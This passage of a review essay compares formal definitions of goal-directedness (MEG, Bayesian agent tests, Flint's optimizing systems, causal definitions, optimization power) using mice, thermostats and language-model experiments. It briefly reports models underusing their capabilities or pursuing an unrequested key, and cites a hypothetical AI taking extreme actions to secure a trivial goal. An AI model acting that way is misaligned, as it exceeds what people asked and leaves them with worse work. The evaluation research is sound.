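Kenton and colleagues suggested that one could also model the pair as a single agent pursuing the reward, but gave no argument for this. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this simpler model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, meaning that both give the same results under every intervention the simpler model can represent. They also prove that if none of the parts has a mechanism that responds to anything, the whole can't be a non-trivial agent, provided the simpler model doesn't merge different values of the inputs to its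 decision.

They then used a simulation to test how well countries can be modelled as agents. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total voted on how much to pollute, and then they changed how much individual citizens valued polluting. They fitted a utility function to each country and used it to predict the new pollution levels. For comparison, they also predicted that pollution levels would stay the same.

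| Voting method | Error, countries as agents | Error, no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, people report how much they value each option and pay for any loss their report causes others. Treating countries as agents removed 95% of the error with this method and about 89% with the median vote. When each country let one randomly chosen citizen set its level, treating countries as agents did worse than predicting no change. This last result is hard to interpret because the outcome depends on who is chosen, so any model that predicts a single level will often be far off.

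## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Jørgensen and colleagues used prediction to test their models of countries, while MacDermott and colleagues use it to define goal-directedness. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is how much better than chance we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given utility function with some degree of competence. MEG gives a number instead of a yes or no, and it works on an ordinary causal graph, so nobody has to decide which variables are mechanisms.

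### Scoring a mouse that makes mistakes

A goal predicts nothing definite until we say how competent the system is. Assuming perfect competence would be too strict, because a single wrong turn would then have a probability of zero. MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of competence, in three steps:

1. For each expected utility that some policy can achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it, meaning the one with the highest entropy.
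2. Pick whichever of these policies best predicts the system, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the system does.
3. Subtract the score of a uniform guess.

As a formula,

*MEG* = max over *q* of the average, under the system's policy, of the sum over all decisions of [ln *q*(action) − ln(1 / number of possible actions)]

where *q* ranges over the policies from the first step.

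A mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. We suppose its utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best predictor gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8 on both sides, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A uniform guess scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19 nats. (A nat is the unit we get by using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit.

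Using the most random policies keeps MEG from counting regularities that the goal doesn't explain. Suppose another mouse always goes to cheese on its left but goes to cheese on its right only 60% of the time. Someone who knew its whole policy could predict its moves better than chance by 0.36 nats. But this mouse gets the cheese as often as the first one, so its MEG is also 0.19. The rest of its predictability comes from a bias to the left that is unrelated to getting cheese.

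MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Each trial with the perfect mouse doubles the odds, so ten trials give 1,024 to 1. Ten trials with the 80% mouse typically give about 7 to 1. The alternative is always a random policy, whereas in Orseau and colleagues' test it was a rule. A toy built to roll towards cheese would therefore also score 0.69, and a simpler explanation of its movement would not lower the score.

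### Rescaling, bounds and intermediate goals

MEG stays the same if every utility is increased by the same number or multiplied by the same nonzero number, because the set of most-random policies doesn't change. A similar method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, lacks this property because it puts the utilities straight into a formula for the action probabilities. Doubling the utilities would change the perfect mouse's average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018.

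Because "any number except zero" includes −1, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, as high as a mouse that always succeeds. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance was an accident. They add that the score could be made negative for any policy that does worse than random, but they leave the sign out for simplicity. Anyone using MEG to check an AI system would want to restore the sign, because it distinguishes a system that reliably thwarts a goal from one that reliably serves it.

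The score is never negative, and its maximum is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. For twenty moves with four options each, the maximum is 27.7 nats. A uniformly random policy scores 0, and a policy that is uniquely best or uniquely worst scores the maximum. Because longer tasks allow higher scores, a score of 10 in one environment may indicate less goal-directedness than a score of 5 in another.

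If a system's decisions don't affect a utility function, its MEG for that function is 0. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random policy achieving it is the uniform one, which predicts the system's decisions no better than a uniform guess.

The last result concerns intermediate goals. Suppose a system's decisions affect a target only through some intermediate variables, so that once we know those variables, knowing the decisions gives us no more information about the target. Then the system's MEG for the intermediate variables is at least as high as its MEG for the target. As MacDermott and colleagues put it, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow. The proof assigns each state of the intermediate variables the average utility of the target states it leads to. Every policy then has the same expected utility under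 both utility functions, so the two functions predict the system's decisions equally well.

The condition fails for the perfect mouse's final position alone, which doesn't determine whether it gets the cheese, because the cheese could be on either side. The mouse ends up on the right half the time, as it would by chance, so its MEG for position alone is 0. If we consider its position together with the cheese's, the condition holds and its MEG is 0.69. The theorem means that anyone looking for evidence of distant goals only has to look at nearer ones. It also means that MEG can't distinguish what a system wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means, a distinction that Kenton and colleagues' terminal edges were designed to make.

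### Searching for the best prediction

For longer tasks, MacDermott and colleagues find the most random policies with a method called soft value iteration. It works in a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Starting from the last step and working backwards, it gives each action a value:

*Q_t*(*a*) = average of [utility at step *t* + (1/*β*) × ln(sum over next actions *a′* of exp(*β* × *Q_t+1*(*a′*)))]

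At the last step, *Q* includes only the utility. The policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × *Q*), where *β* represents competence. When *β* is 0, the policy is random. As *β* grows, the policy settles on the best actions, and when *β* is negative, it favours the worst. For the 80% mouse, *β* is ln 2.

The logarithmic term is a softened maximum. If the next two actions are worth 1 and 0, it equals 1.31 when *β* is 1 and almost exactly 1 when *β* is 10. The excess over 1 is a bonus for not committing to a single action, which makes the policy as random as possible for its expected utility.

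The last step is to find the *β* that predicts best. As *β* increases, the predictive score changes at a rate equal to the system's expected utility minus the model's. So the algorithm raises *β* if the system gets more expected utility than the model, and lowers *β* if the system gets less. The score has a single peak, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one.

The system affects that rate only through its expected utility, and all systems score 0 when *β* is 0. So two systems with the same expected utility in the same environment have the same MEG for that utility function, even if they behave very differently. The two mice that get the cheese 80% of the time are an example.

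When the utility function is unknown, as is often the case, MacDermott and colleagues take a class of functions and use the highest MEG that any of them gives. The class can also be every function of some chosen target variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can prefer getting it, prefer avoiding it, or be indifferent. For a system that follows instructions, the targets have to include the instruction. Otherwise, a robot that goes left or right on command will appear to have no goal.

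For larger classes of utility functions, a neural network represents the function, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights along with *β*. The score may have many local maxima, so the search can stop at one that isn't the highest. The result is only a lower bound on MEG.

### Results in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind carries it one square further up than its chosen move would. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

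In their first experiment, they made the best policy move at random with probability *ε*. At *ε* = 0.1, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. At *ε* = 0.5 the two scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 0.9 both were below 0.1. The true-reward score was much lower at *ε* = 0.1, even though nine moves in ten were still deliberate, because known-utility MEG depends only on expected utility. A score of 2.4 means that a policy much closer to random could have earned the same reward. Such a policy would presumably be careful where mistakes lose a lot of reward, such as beside the cliff, and careless elsewhere.

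In the second experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured a policy that was optimal for each size.

| Goal squares | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" describes known-utility MEG as falling when the task gets easier, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies succeed. The first three rows fit that description, but the score rises in the fourth, and the paper doesn't discuss this rise. An optimal policy's score depends on how much choice the goal leaves open. Enlarging the goal region can create ties between routes or break them, so the score need not fall steadily.

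Unknown-utility MEG hardly changes. Even with four goal squares available, the optimal policy heads for the nearest ones, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the true reward does. The first row also shows that the search misses the maximum. The true reward scores 37.8 and the network should be able to represent it, so the maximum should be at least 37.8, but the search found only 34.3 on average. If it misses by similar amounts in the other rows, the small differences between them mean little.

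### Which variables, and which situations

MEG avoids trivial goals by leaving the system's own actions out of the targets. If the targets include those actions and whatever they respond to, Shah's construction applies and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative.

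Leaving out too much causes the opposite error, because a system's MEG may be misleadingly low if it pursues something that nobody thought to include. The level of detail also affects the measure. Recording the mouse's direction as one of 360 headings instead of left or right would raise the maximum MEG from 0.69 to 5.9 nats. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise treating MEG as the evidence of goals that a particular set of variables provides, and not treating a lack of evidence as a lack of goals.

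MEG also depends on the situations a system gets into. For example, a robot might choose between two equally rewarding rooms, A and B, and then make 100 moves, with four options each time. In room A it always makes the one best move, and in room B it moves at random. If it chooses room A, its MEG is about 139 nats. A second robot, identical except that it chooses room B, has an MEG of 0. The two policies differ in only one state, and the second robot would behave just like the first if it were put in room A.

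MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions, like those Kenton and colleagues use, might separate real goals from ones that happen to fit a particular set of situations. Inference without such tests is limited. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how an agent will behave in new environments, given only its past behaviour and the assumption that it acts on a model of the world. Computing MEG already requires running other policies in the environment, and may be impractical for large systems.

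### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard offer several counterexamples to MEG. In the first, a mouse wanders through a grid with no cheese in it. Every strategy is equally good, so they argue that random wandering counts as pursuing cheese. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse, and its behaviour is trivially optimal because it can't move. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

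MEG is 0 in all three cases. Without cheese, the mouse's decisions can't affect the utility, so MEG is 0 by the result about causal influence. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote but reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. That is true, but 0 is the lowest score on the scale and means that supposing a goal doesn't help to predict any of them. The stone scores 0 for the same reason, as Rajcic and Søgaard more or less concede.

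They think the black hole may be harder to dismiss, because the mouse's choice affects its route there. Whether the result about causal influence covers this case depends on how we draw the graph. But its proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility, which is true here, so the score is still 0. If the utility also depends on the mouse's route, a mouse that always goes left could score above 0. It would then count as having a goal about routes, which seems fair.

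The first example still holds in part, because a hungry mouse that searches an empty grid, not knowing it is empty, gets the same score as one that doesn't care about cheese. MEG can't detect a goal that the system has no way to advance. Testing the mouse in a grid with cheese would give a score for a different situation.

The objection about granularity still applies in full. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached, such as winning a tennis match and winning it within a certain number of minutes. If a player always wins quickly, both goals may predict the same shots. CliffWorld has this problem, because a policy trained to reach any of four squares looks as if its goal is to reach only the nearest ones. New situations, such as a match that can't be won quickly, can distinguish some of these goals, but another condition can always be added.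 Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, while *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers it an advantage of such measures that they make the candidate goals explicit.

They also object that a causal graph for a single agent can't represent two mice that each base their moves on what the other will do. We can still compute one mouse's MEG by treating the other's policy as a fixed part of the environment. But the score wouldn't reliably predict what happens when the first mouse changes its behaviour and the second responds.

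### Measuring goal-directedness without naming a goal

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how much more likely a policy is to arise from optimizing a randomly chosen reward than from choosing actions at random. They don't look for the goal that best predicts the policy. To estimate the ratio, they generate many policies of both kinds and train a classifier to tell them apart. A policy's goal-directedness is *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the classifier's probability that the policy came from optimizing a reward, so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9. In a stricter version, the reward is zero or nearly zero in most places, which favours policies that plan ahead.

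The first test used 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each. Policies that optimized a reward tended to stay put less often and to pass through states with more exits. The classifier could use these features to distinguish optimized policies from random ones, but not policies with sparse rewards from policies with dense rewards.

Tests in a taxi simulation with 500 states were less encouraging. Xu and Rivera took policies that had learned to deliver passengers and changed 70 to 80 of their actions, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera call their tests of generalization in this environment inconclusive.

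They also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematical problems, using the error on one random token, ten random tokens, or all tokens of each text. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations on one set of problems ranked models trained on another set in the right order, rating the one-token models most goal-directed. This is far from detecting goals, because nothing in the experiment indicates that a model trained on one token per text pursues anything. The classifier may have recognized only the training method.

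In a similar experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly. But the classifiers used raw weights, and many different sets of weights can perform the same task, so the experiment provides little evidence about methods that use activations.

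### Whether a system uses the abilities it has

A strong chess player who isn't trying may do no better than a weak one who is. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the MEG paper, has since led work that separates the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, often equate goal-directedness with task performance. For a known utility function the objection is exactly right, since a system's expected utility fixes its MEG. They define goal-directedness instead as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal":

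*GD* = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the system's capabilities − random performance)

A model that builds a 17 cm tower from two blocks scores 2/3 if stacking them at random gives 15 cm on average and the model's abilities would allow 18 cm. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, even if a more capable system would have done better. Unlike MEG, the measure is negative for a system that does worse than random. It is undefined for the stone and the empty grid, where the formula gives zero divided by zero.

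Everitt and colleagues tested a model on parts of a task separately to find out what it could do. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, using measurements with a typical error of 10%. They first asked it only to estimate a block's height, with no limit on measurements, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by a system that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. The average height of these towers was the benchmark for full effort.

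They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, running each 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. All of them took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others when they also had to work out which arrangement to build.

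The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still fell short of the benchmark. Everitt and colleagues also checked whether the models did worse only because the larger tasks involved more text. When they led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the whole task.

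The shortfall might still have a cause other than lack of effort. A model might be good at every part of a task but bad at combining them, which would be a missing capability. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, which makes this less likely. Training might also have taught the models to be brief. In that case they were pursuing a different goal, and the score measures only how far they pursued the one in the prompt.

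Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, found a comparable gap on a larger scale. They used fifteen model services' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks to predict how well each would carry out individual operations in τ²-Bench, a test of language models as agents. Models with similar capabilities often differed substantially in how well they did so, and the differences were consistent across subsets of tasks.

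A system can also fail because its internal picture of its surroundings is inaccurate. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. Its moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and more cluttered, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. They also trained decoders on the model's activations and recovered its rough internal map of its own position and the goal's. Its moves were broadly consistent with that map, so some moves that look aimless may make sense given that map.

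When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. MEG counts those moves as errors if reaching the goal square is the only target. If the targets also include the key, a utility function that gives it some value might predict the model's moves better, although nobody had asked the model to collect it.

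## The five definitions applied to the same systems

Most of the examples so far came from people proposing or attacking one definition, which makes the definitions hard to compare. We can compare them by applying all five to a simple thermostat. The room is too cold or too hot, with equal probability, and the thermostat either heats or cools it. Heating a cold room or cooling a hot one makes it comfortable, and the wrong action leaves it uncomfortable. None of the papers gives numbers for a thermostat, so the figures below are new calculations from their formulas.

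### Four versions of one thermostat

Optimization power needs a default distribution. If the default is to heat or cool at random, the room becomes comfortable half the time, so a comfortable room scores 1 bit and an uncomfortable one scores 0. An uncertain result gets the average score of its possible outcomes, as in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. For MEG, the thermostat has the same structure as the mouse that MacDermott and colleagues describe, with hot and cold rooms in place of cheese on the left and right. They give a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time a score of 0.19 nats, which is 0.28 bits.

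| Thermostat | Optimization power, bits per decision | MEG, bits per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 1 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 1 |

The measures agree only about the thermostat that is always right. The random thermostat gets half a bit of optimization power because lucky successes add to the score and failures never subtract. The thermostat that is always wrong gets the highest possible MEG, as does the mouse that always runs away from the cheese.

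The gap at 80% depends on what we count as one outcome. In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader noticed that a machine scores more bits if it solves the same puzzle twice, which makes it look stronger than it is, and suggested dividing by the number of runs. The table does this by averaging the scores of individual decisions. But we could also treat 100 decisions as a single outcome, rank the outcomes by how often the room became comfortable, and divide the score by 100. A thermostat acting at random would get at least 80 decisions right about once in 1.8 billion runs. Getting 80 right therefore scores 30.7 bits, or 0.31 per decision. For longer runs at 80%, the score per decision approaches 0.28.

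That is exactly the MEG. Over a long run, both measure how unlikely random choices are to do as well. The random version's optimization power per decision also falls towards 0, so the two measures then disagree only about the thermostat that is always wrong. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making MEG negative for systems that do worse than chance, which would remove most of that disagreement.

The measures still have different limits. Optimization power can't exceed the improbability of the best outcome, however much work goes into reaching it. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin not land heads. It would score about one bit even if it vaporized the coin and built a power station around a star to keep checking that the coin was gone. MEG adds up over decisions, so a long project like this could score far more. MEG also has a fixed baseline,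 the uniform guess, whereas the analyst chooses the default for optimization power. If the default were a switched-off thermostat and the room never became comfortable by itself, a single success would score infinitely many bits.

### Ten correct steps

Suppose the thermostat is right ten times in a row, five times in a cold room and five in a hot one. If comfort is the only candidate goal in the Bayesian test, and every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, this record has a probability of 1/11 under the agent explanation.

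The device explanation depends on which devices we allow. If they learn a response to each condition separately, each set of five identical responses has a probability of 1/6, which gives 1/36 for both. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is then

(1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) = 0.77

But we could instead allow just four rules, all error-free: always heat, always cool, do the right thing, and do the wrong thing. If the rules have equal weight, the record has a probability of 1/4 under the device explanation, because only one of the four fits it. The probability of an agent then drops to 0.27.

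The same ten steps therefore favour an agent with one set of devices and a device with the other. This fits the informal judgement of Orseau and colleagues, who put the thermostat on a "knife edge" because its rule and its goal take about equally long to state. The disagreement remains after 100 correct steps, half in each condition, when the probability of an agent is 0.96 with the first set and 0.04 with the second. The second probability is so low because the agent might make errors and the devices can't, so the right rule predicts each correct step with certainty and the agent explanation doesn't. If the agent can't make errors either, its probability is 0.8 after ten steps, and further correct steps don't change it.

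With the devices that learn, the other versions of the thermostat give these results over ten steps:

- If it is right four times out of five in each condition, the probability of an agent is 0.65.
- If it acts at random and happens to be right three times in one condition and twice in the other, the probability is 0.56, although tossing a coin would predict its actions better than either explanation does.
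- If it is always wrong, the probability is 0.77, the same as if it is always right.

The last result comes from allowing error rates up to 1. With only two actions, an agent that always errs is as predictable as one that never does. If we assumed that agents err less than half the time, the probability for the thermostat that is always wrong would fall to about 0.3%. The Bayesian test and MEG share this peculiarity, and a small change to either would remove it.

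### The room and the wiring

Flint's definition needs more than two temperatures, so suppose that each action moves the room by one degree. The room and a thermostat that is always right form an optimizing system, since the temperature heads for the comfortable range from any starting point and returns if someone opens a window. The version that is right 80% of the time also forms one, with the temperature moving toward that range by an average of 0.6 degrees per step. The random version doesn't, because the temperature wanders. The version that is always wrong does form an optimizing system, but its target is the hottest or coldest temperature the equipment can produce, and the room returns to that extreme after a small disturbance.

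*The ground of optimization* mentions a heat regulator only in passing, as something people can describe without adding that it will eventually decay, so applying its definition to a thermostat requires inference. Flint's scales would place the thermostat nearer to the robot with the ball than to the tree, because we can tell the thermostat from the room it acts on, and turning a dial changes its target.

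Kenton and colleagues concluded that a thermostat alone isn't an agent, but that the thermostat and its designers together form one. We can adapt their test by swapping the wires, so that the command to heat cools the room and the command to cool heats it. A thermostat that was always right still follows the same rule but is now always wrong. Its optimization power falls from 1 bit to 0, but its MEG stays at 1.

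### The ball, the rock, the tree and the go network

The table adds the four other systems. A dagger marks a verdict that the definition's own authors stated. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions, some of them based on a closely related example.

| System | Optimization power | Flint's optimizing system | Agents and devices | Causal definition | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, always right | 1 bit | Yes, with the room | On the borderline† | No, but yes with its designers† | 1 bit |
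| Ball in a valley | None or many bits, depending on the default | Yes, weakly† | Device | No | 0, or 1 bit per move if its direction is a decision |
| Rock in a pipe | Many bits, but no reason to ascribe a goal | No | Tie, or device if the pipe varies | No† | 0 |
| Tree | Many bits | Yes, but not an agent† | Probably agent | No, but yes with evolution | Above 0 |
| Frozen go network | Many bits per win | Not alone, but yes with the board and opponent | Agent† | No, but yes with its training† | High |

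The ball's score depends on the default. If we divide the valley into 1,024 equal patches and the ball is equally likely to be in any of them by default, reaching the lowest patch scores 10 bits. If the default includes gravity, the ball would end up there anyway, so it scores 0. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether the principle of least action, a law of physics that determines the paths of moving objects, would count as infinitely intelligent, since the path it gives is always better than any the reader could find. We can answer this with Yudkowsky's description test, because the laws of motion predict the path without referring to a goal.

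Orseau and colleagues make the same point about a falling stone, so they would presumably classify the ball as a device. That classification depends on allowing the rule "roll downhill". If a device had to learn a separate response for every position in the valley, the goal of reaching the bottom would soon become the better explanation. A valley with a dip partway down would help distinguish the two explanations, because a ball settles in the dip, while something aiming for the bottom would try to get out.

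The ball's MEG depends on whether rolling left or right counts as a decision. In *Agency from a Causal Perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues say that an agent needs options, and that its choice must in some sense be able to go either way, even if that choice is caused and predictable. A ball on a slope doesn't seem to have options. If we treated left and right as options anyway, the ball would score 1 bit per move for getting to the bottom, as much as the best thermostat.

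If a tumbling rock had a 1 in 1,024 chance of blocking the pipe, blocking it scores 10 bits for anyone who ranks that outcome first. But the ranking doesn't help predict anything else the rock does. If someone pushes it out of the pipe, it stays out, like the rock on a beach in Flint's own example, which has no tendency to move towards a target. The tumbling rock has only one option, so its MEG is 0.

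The verdicts on the tree are less certain. Yudkowsky suggests that goal-based explanations work best when disturbing a system makes its intermediate steps hard to predict but leaves its final result predictable. The tree, unlike the ball, meets this condition. After a storm, nobody can say exactly where new branches will sprout, but the tree will probably still reach its full size. An observer who knew little botany would also predict more from "it grows towards the light" than from any rule they could write down, though nobody has run the Bayesian test on a tree. Under the causal definition, the verdict depends on what would happen if light stopped feeding the tree. The tree would probably keep growing towards the light, and only evolution would change that, which makes it similar to the thermostat.

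The go network scores highly on any measure of results. If random play would beat a certain opponent once in a million games, each win counts as about 20 bits of optimization. It doesn't matter that the network is deterministic. A comment under Yudkowsky's post calls a program that plays provably perfect checkers the most powerful possible optimizer for that game. Like the network that picks out faces, the go network alone is presumably not an optimizing system under Flint's definition. But the board, opponent and network together tend towards a win for the network, and still do if someone moves a stone, provided the change isn't too damaging.

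### Different objects

Many of the verdicts in the table that seem to contradict each other are about different things. Flint judges the room together with the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues judge the thermostat first, and then the thermostat and its designers. The Bayesian test and MEG apply to the thermostat's policy, and optimization power applies to the state of the room. The entries in the thermostat's row are therefore all consistent with each other, as are most of the entries for the tree.

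Flint rejects natural selection as the part of the tree system that does the optimizing. Selection may explain how the tree came to exist, but it doesn't make this particular tree grow. Kenton and colleagues would include selection, because they want to know what would have made the tree different. Both positions are reasonable, since Flint's concerns the tree's growth and theirs concerns the origin of its way of growing. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction about the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers optimized once, when they built it, but the machine had to optimize each game separately.

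### Different evidence

Two definitions can apply to the same object but depend on different evidence. Optimization power depends on the outcome, the Bayesian test and MEG depend on behaviour in the situations that arise, and the causal definition depends on responses to interventions. We can check how much this difference matters for the thermostat by using its behaviour with swapped wires as evidence in the behavioural tests.

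Suppose half the rooms have normal wiring, half have swapped wiring, and the thermostat can't detect which wiring a room has. A thermostat that always succeeds in normal rooms always fails in the others, so it succeeds half the time overall, and its MEG for the combined set of rooms is 0. If it acts ten times with each kind of wiring, five times in the cold and five in the heat, the Bayesian calculation is the same as for the rock in the widened pipe, and the odds are again about 32,000 to 1 in favour of a device.

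With this evidence, the Bayesian test and MEG agree with the causal definition that the thermostat alone isn't an agent. A thermostat that could detect the wiring and reverse its rule would get 1 bit of MEG and pass the causal test. Swapped wires may be an unfair test, since nobody expects a thermostat to cope with them, but that objection is to the choice of evidence and applies to all three definitions.

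### Different scales

The definitions also disagree because some give a number and others give a yes or no. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree, even though the definition sounds like a yes or no, and doesn't count the ball as a goal-directed agent. So Flint's "yes" for the ball and the causal definition's "no" differ mainly over how weak a case should count.

Researchers don't always keep to one scale. Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes the thermostat, but MacDermott and Everitt, who both worked on it, are also authors of *Agency from a Causal Perspective*, which ranks a thermostat below a fish and a fish below a person. That essay lists eight dimensions of agency:

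- how many options a system has
- how much influence its actions have
- how quickly it adapts
- how effectively it adapts
- how many changes in its environment it can adapt to
- how many different goals it can adapt to
- how coherently it pursues a goal over time
- whether it preserves itself

On this account, the Go program AlphaGo is more coherent than a person but has far fewer options, so there may be no single answer to which is more of an agent. The essay leaves open how these dimensions relate to optimization power and to Flint's definition.

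The numbers also measure different things. The Bayesian result is a degree of confidence, which can rise from 0.77 to 0.96 just because we watched the thermostat for longer, while the thermostat's MEG per decision stays at 1 bit. A probability of 0.77 doesn't mean that the thermostat is 77% of an agent, and it can't be meaningfully compared with 0.28 bits, which measures a property of a system rather than our confidence about it.

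### The conflict that remains

The disagreement about the frozen Go network is harder to explain away, because Orseau and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both judge the network alone and take into account that it only reacts. Orseau and colleagues still favour calling it an agent, because its goal is much simpler to state than its weights. Kenton and colleagues exclude most trained networks because those networks no longer adapt.

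Testing the thermostat in rooms with swapped wires reconciled the verdicts on it, but a similar test doesn't reconcile the verdicts on the network. Suppose someone alters the game so that each stone the network plays lands on the mirror image of the point it chose. A person would soon notice and compensate, but the network would go on choosing as before and lose. The thermostat's failures with swapped wires exactly cancelled its successes in normal rooms, but the network's losses don't cancel its wins, because random play loses nearly every game on either board. A network that wins every ordinary game and loses every mirrored one still wins half its games, far more than random play would, so its MEG stays above 0. Its goal also still describes it much more briefly than its weights do. But it still fails the causal test, because its policy doesn't respond to the change.

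The definitions would probably disagree about the tree in the same way as they do about the network, though the verdicts on the tree are all inferences. The tree copes with storms, shade and saws, but not with a world in which light is useless to it. The definitions don't conflict over the rock, and their conflicts over the thermostat and the ball come mostly from judging different objects, using different evidence or drawing the line in different places. That leaves the network, on which the papers' own verdicts contradict each other, and the tree, on which they probably would. In both cases the dispute is over whether something that reaches the same result in a great many situations is pursuing a goal if it can't adjust when its own actions stop working.

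## Whether goal-directedness depends on the observer

If goal-directedness depends on the observer, the dispute over the frozen go network may have no answer. The Bayesian test and MEG both develop Dennett's intentional stance, and they are stance-relative because they depend on which description of a system predicts it best. Flint and Kenton and colleagues aim for observer-independent definitions, Flint's based on how a system responds to disturbances and Kenton and colleagues' on how it responds to changed consequences. Optimization power is harder to classify, because its default distribution could describe either the world or somebody's beliefs about it.

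### What somebody has to choose

None of the five definitions gives a verdict until somebody has made a choice.

| Definition | What somebody has to choose | How the choice can change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | An ordering of outcomes and a default distribution | A ball at the bottom of a valley scores many bits, or none if the default includes gravity |
| Flint's optimizing system | A configuration space and the disturbances to allow | Billiard balls don't return to an arrangement, but they do return to rest |
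| Agents and devices | The possible rules and goals, and a prior weight for each | A thermostat is probably an agent with one set of rules and probably a device with another |
| Causal definition | The variables, and which of them are mechanisms | A mouse that sees the cheese is an agent only if the cheese's position is a mechanism |
| MEG | The decision variables and the target variables | A perfect mouse scores 0 for its own position and 0.69 nats for getting the cheese |

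The need to predict a system's behavior limits the observer's choice of configuration space. The positions of billiard balls alone don't determine where they will be next, so a space that omits their velocities describes the system poorly. If the space includes velocities, and we ask only whether some small target set exists, the observer doesn't have to pick a target either, and the balls form an optimizing system. The observer must still choose the level of detail and which disturbances to allow. Describing every atom would make the target set as large as the basin, and hardly any system would qualify if the allowed disturbances included cutting it in half.

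### Frames, knowledge and opinion

The claim that something depends on the observer can mean several things. It can mean that the thing is relative to a frame of reference, as speed is. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train doing 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, but everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. It can also mean that the thing depends on what the observer knows or can compute. For example, only someone who has the key to a coded message or can break the code can predict the next word. Finally, it can mean that the thing is a matter of opinion, as whether a joke is funny may be, so two people can disagree without either being wrong.

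MEG depends on the observer only through the frame, which is the choice of variables. A being that could calculate the movements of every molecule in the perfect mouse could predict what the mouse will do without supposing it has a goal. That being would still get an MEG of 0.69 nats, because the formula compares the mouse's actual policy with a uniform guess and doesn't depend on what anybody knows.

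The result of the Bayesian test does depend on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can apply each kind of explanation, so Orseau and colleagues call their question "observer-relative". The being that can track molecules would give nearly all its prior weight to the correct physical rule and would classify the mouse as a device.

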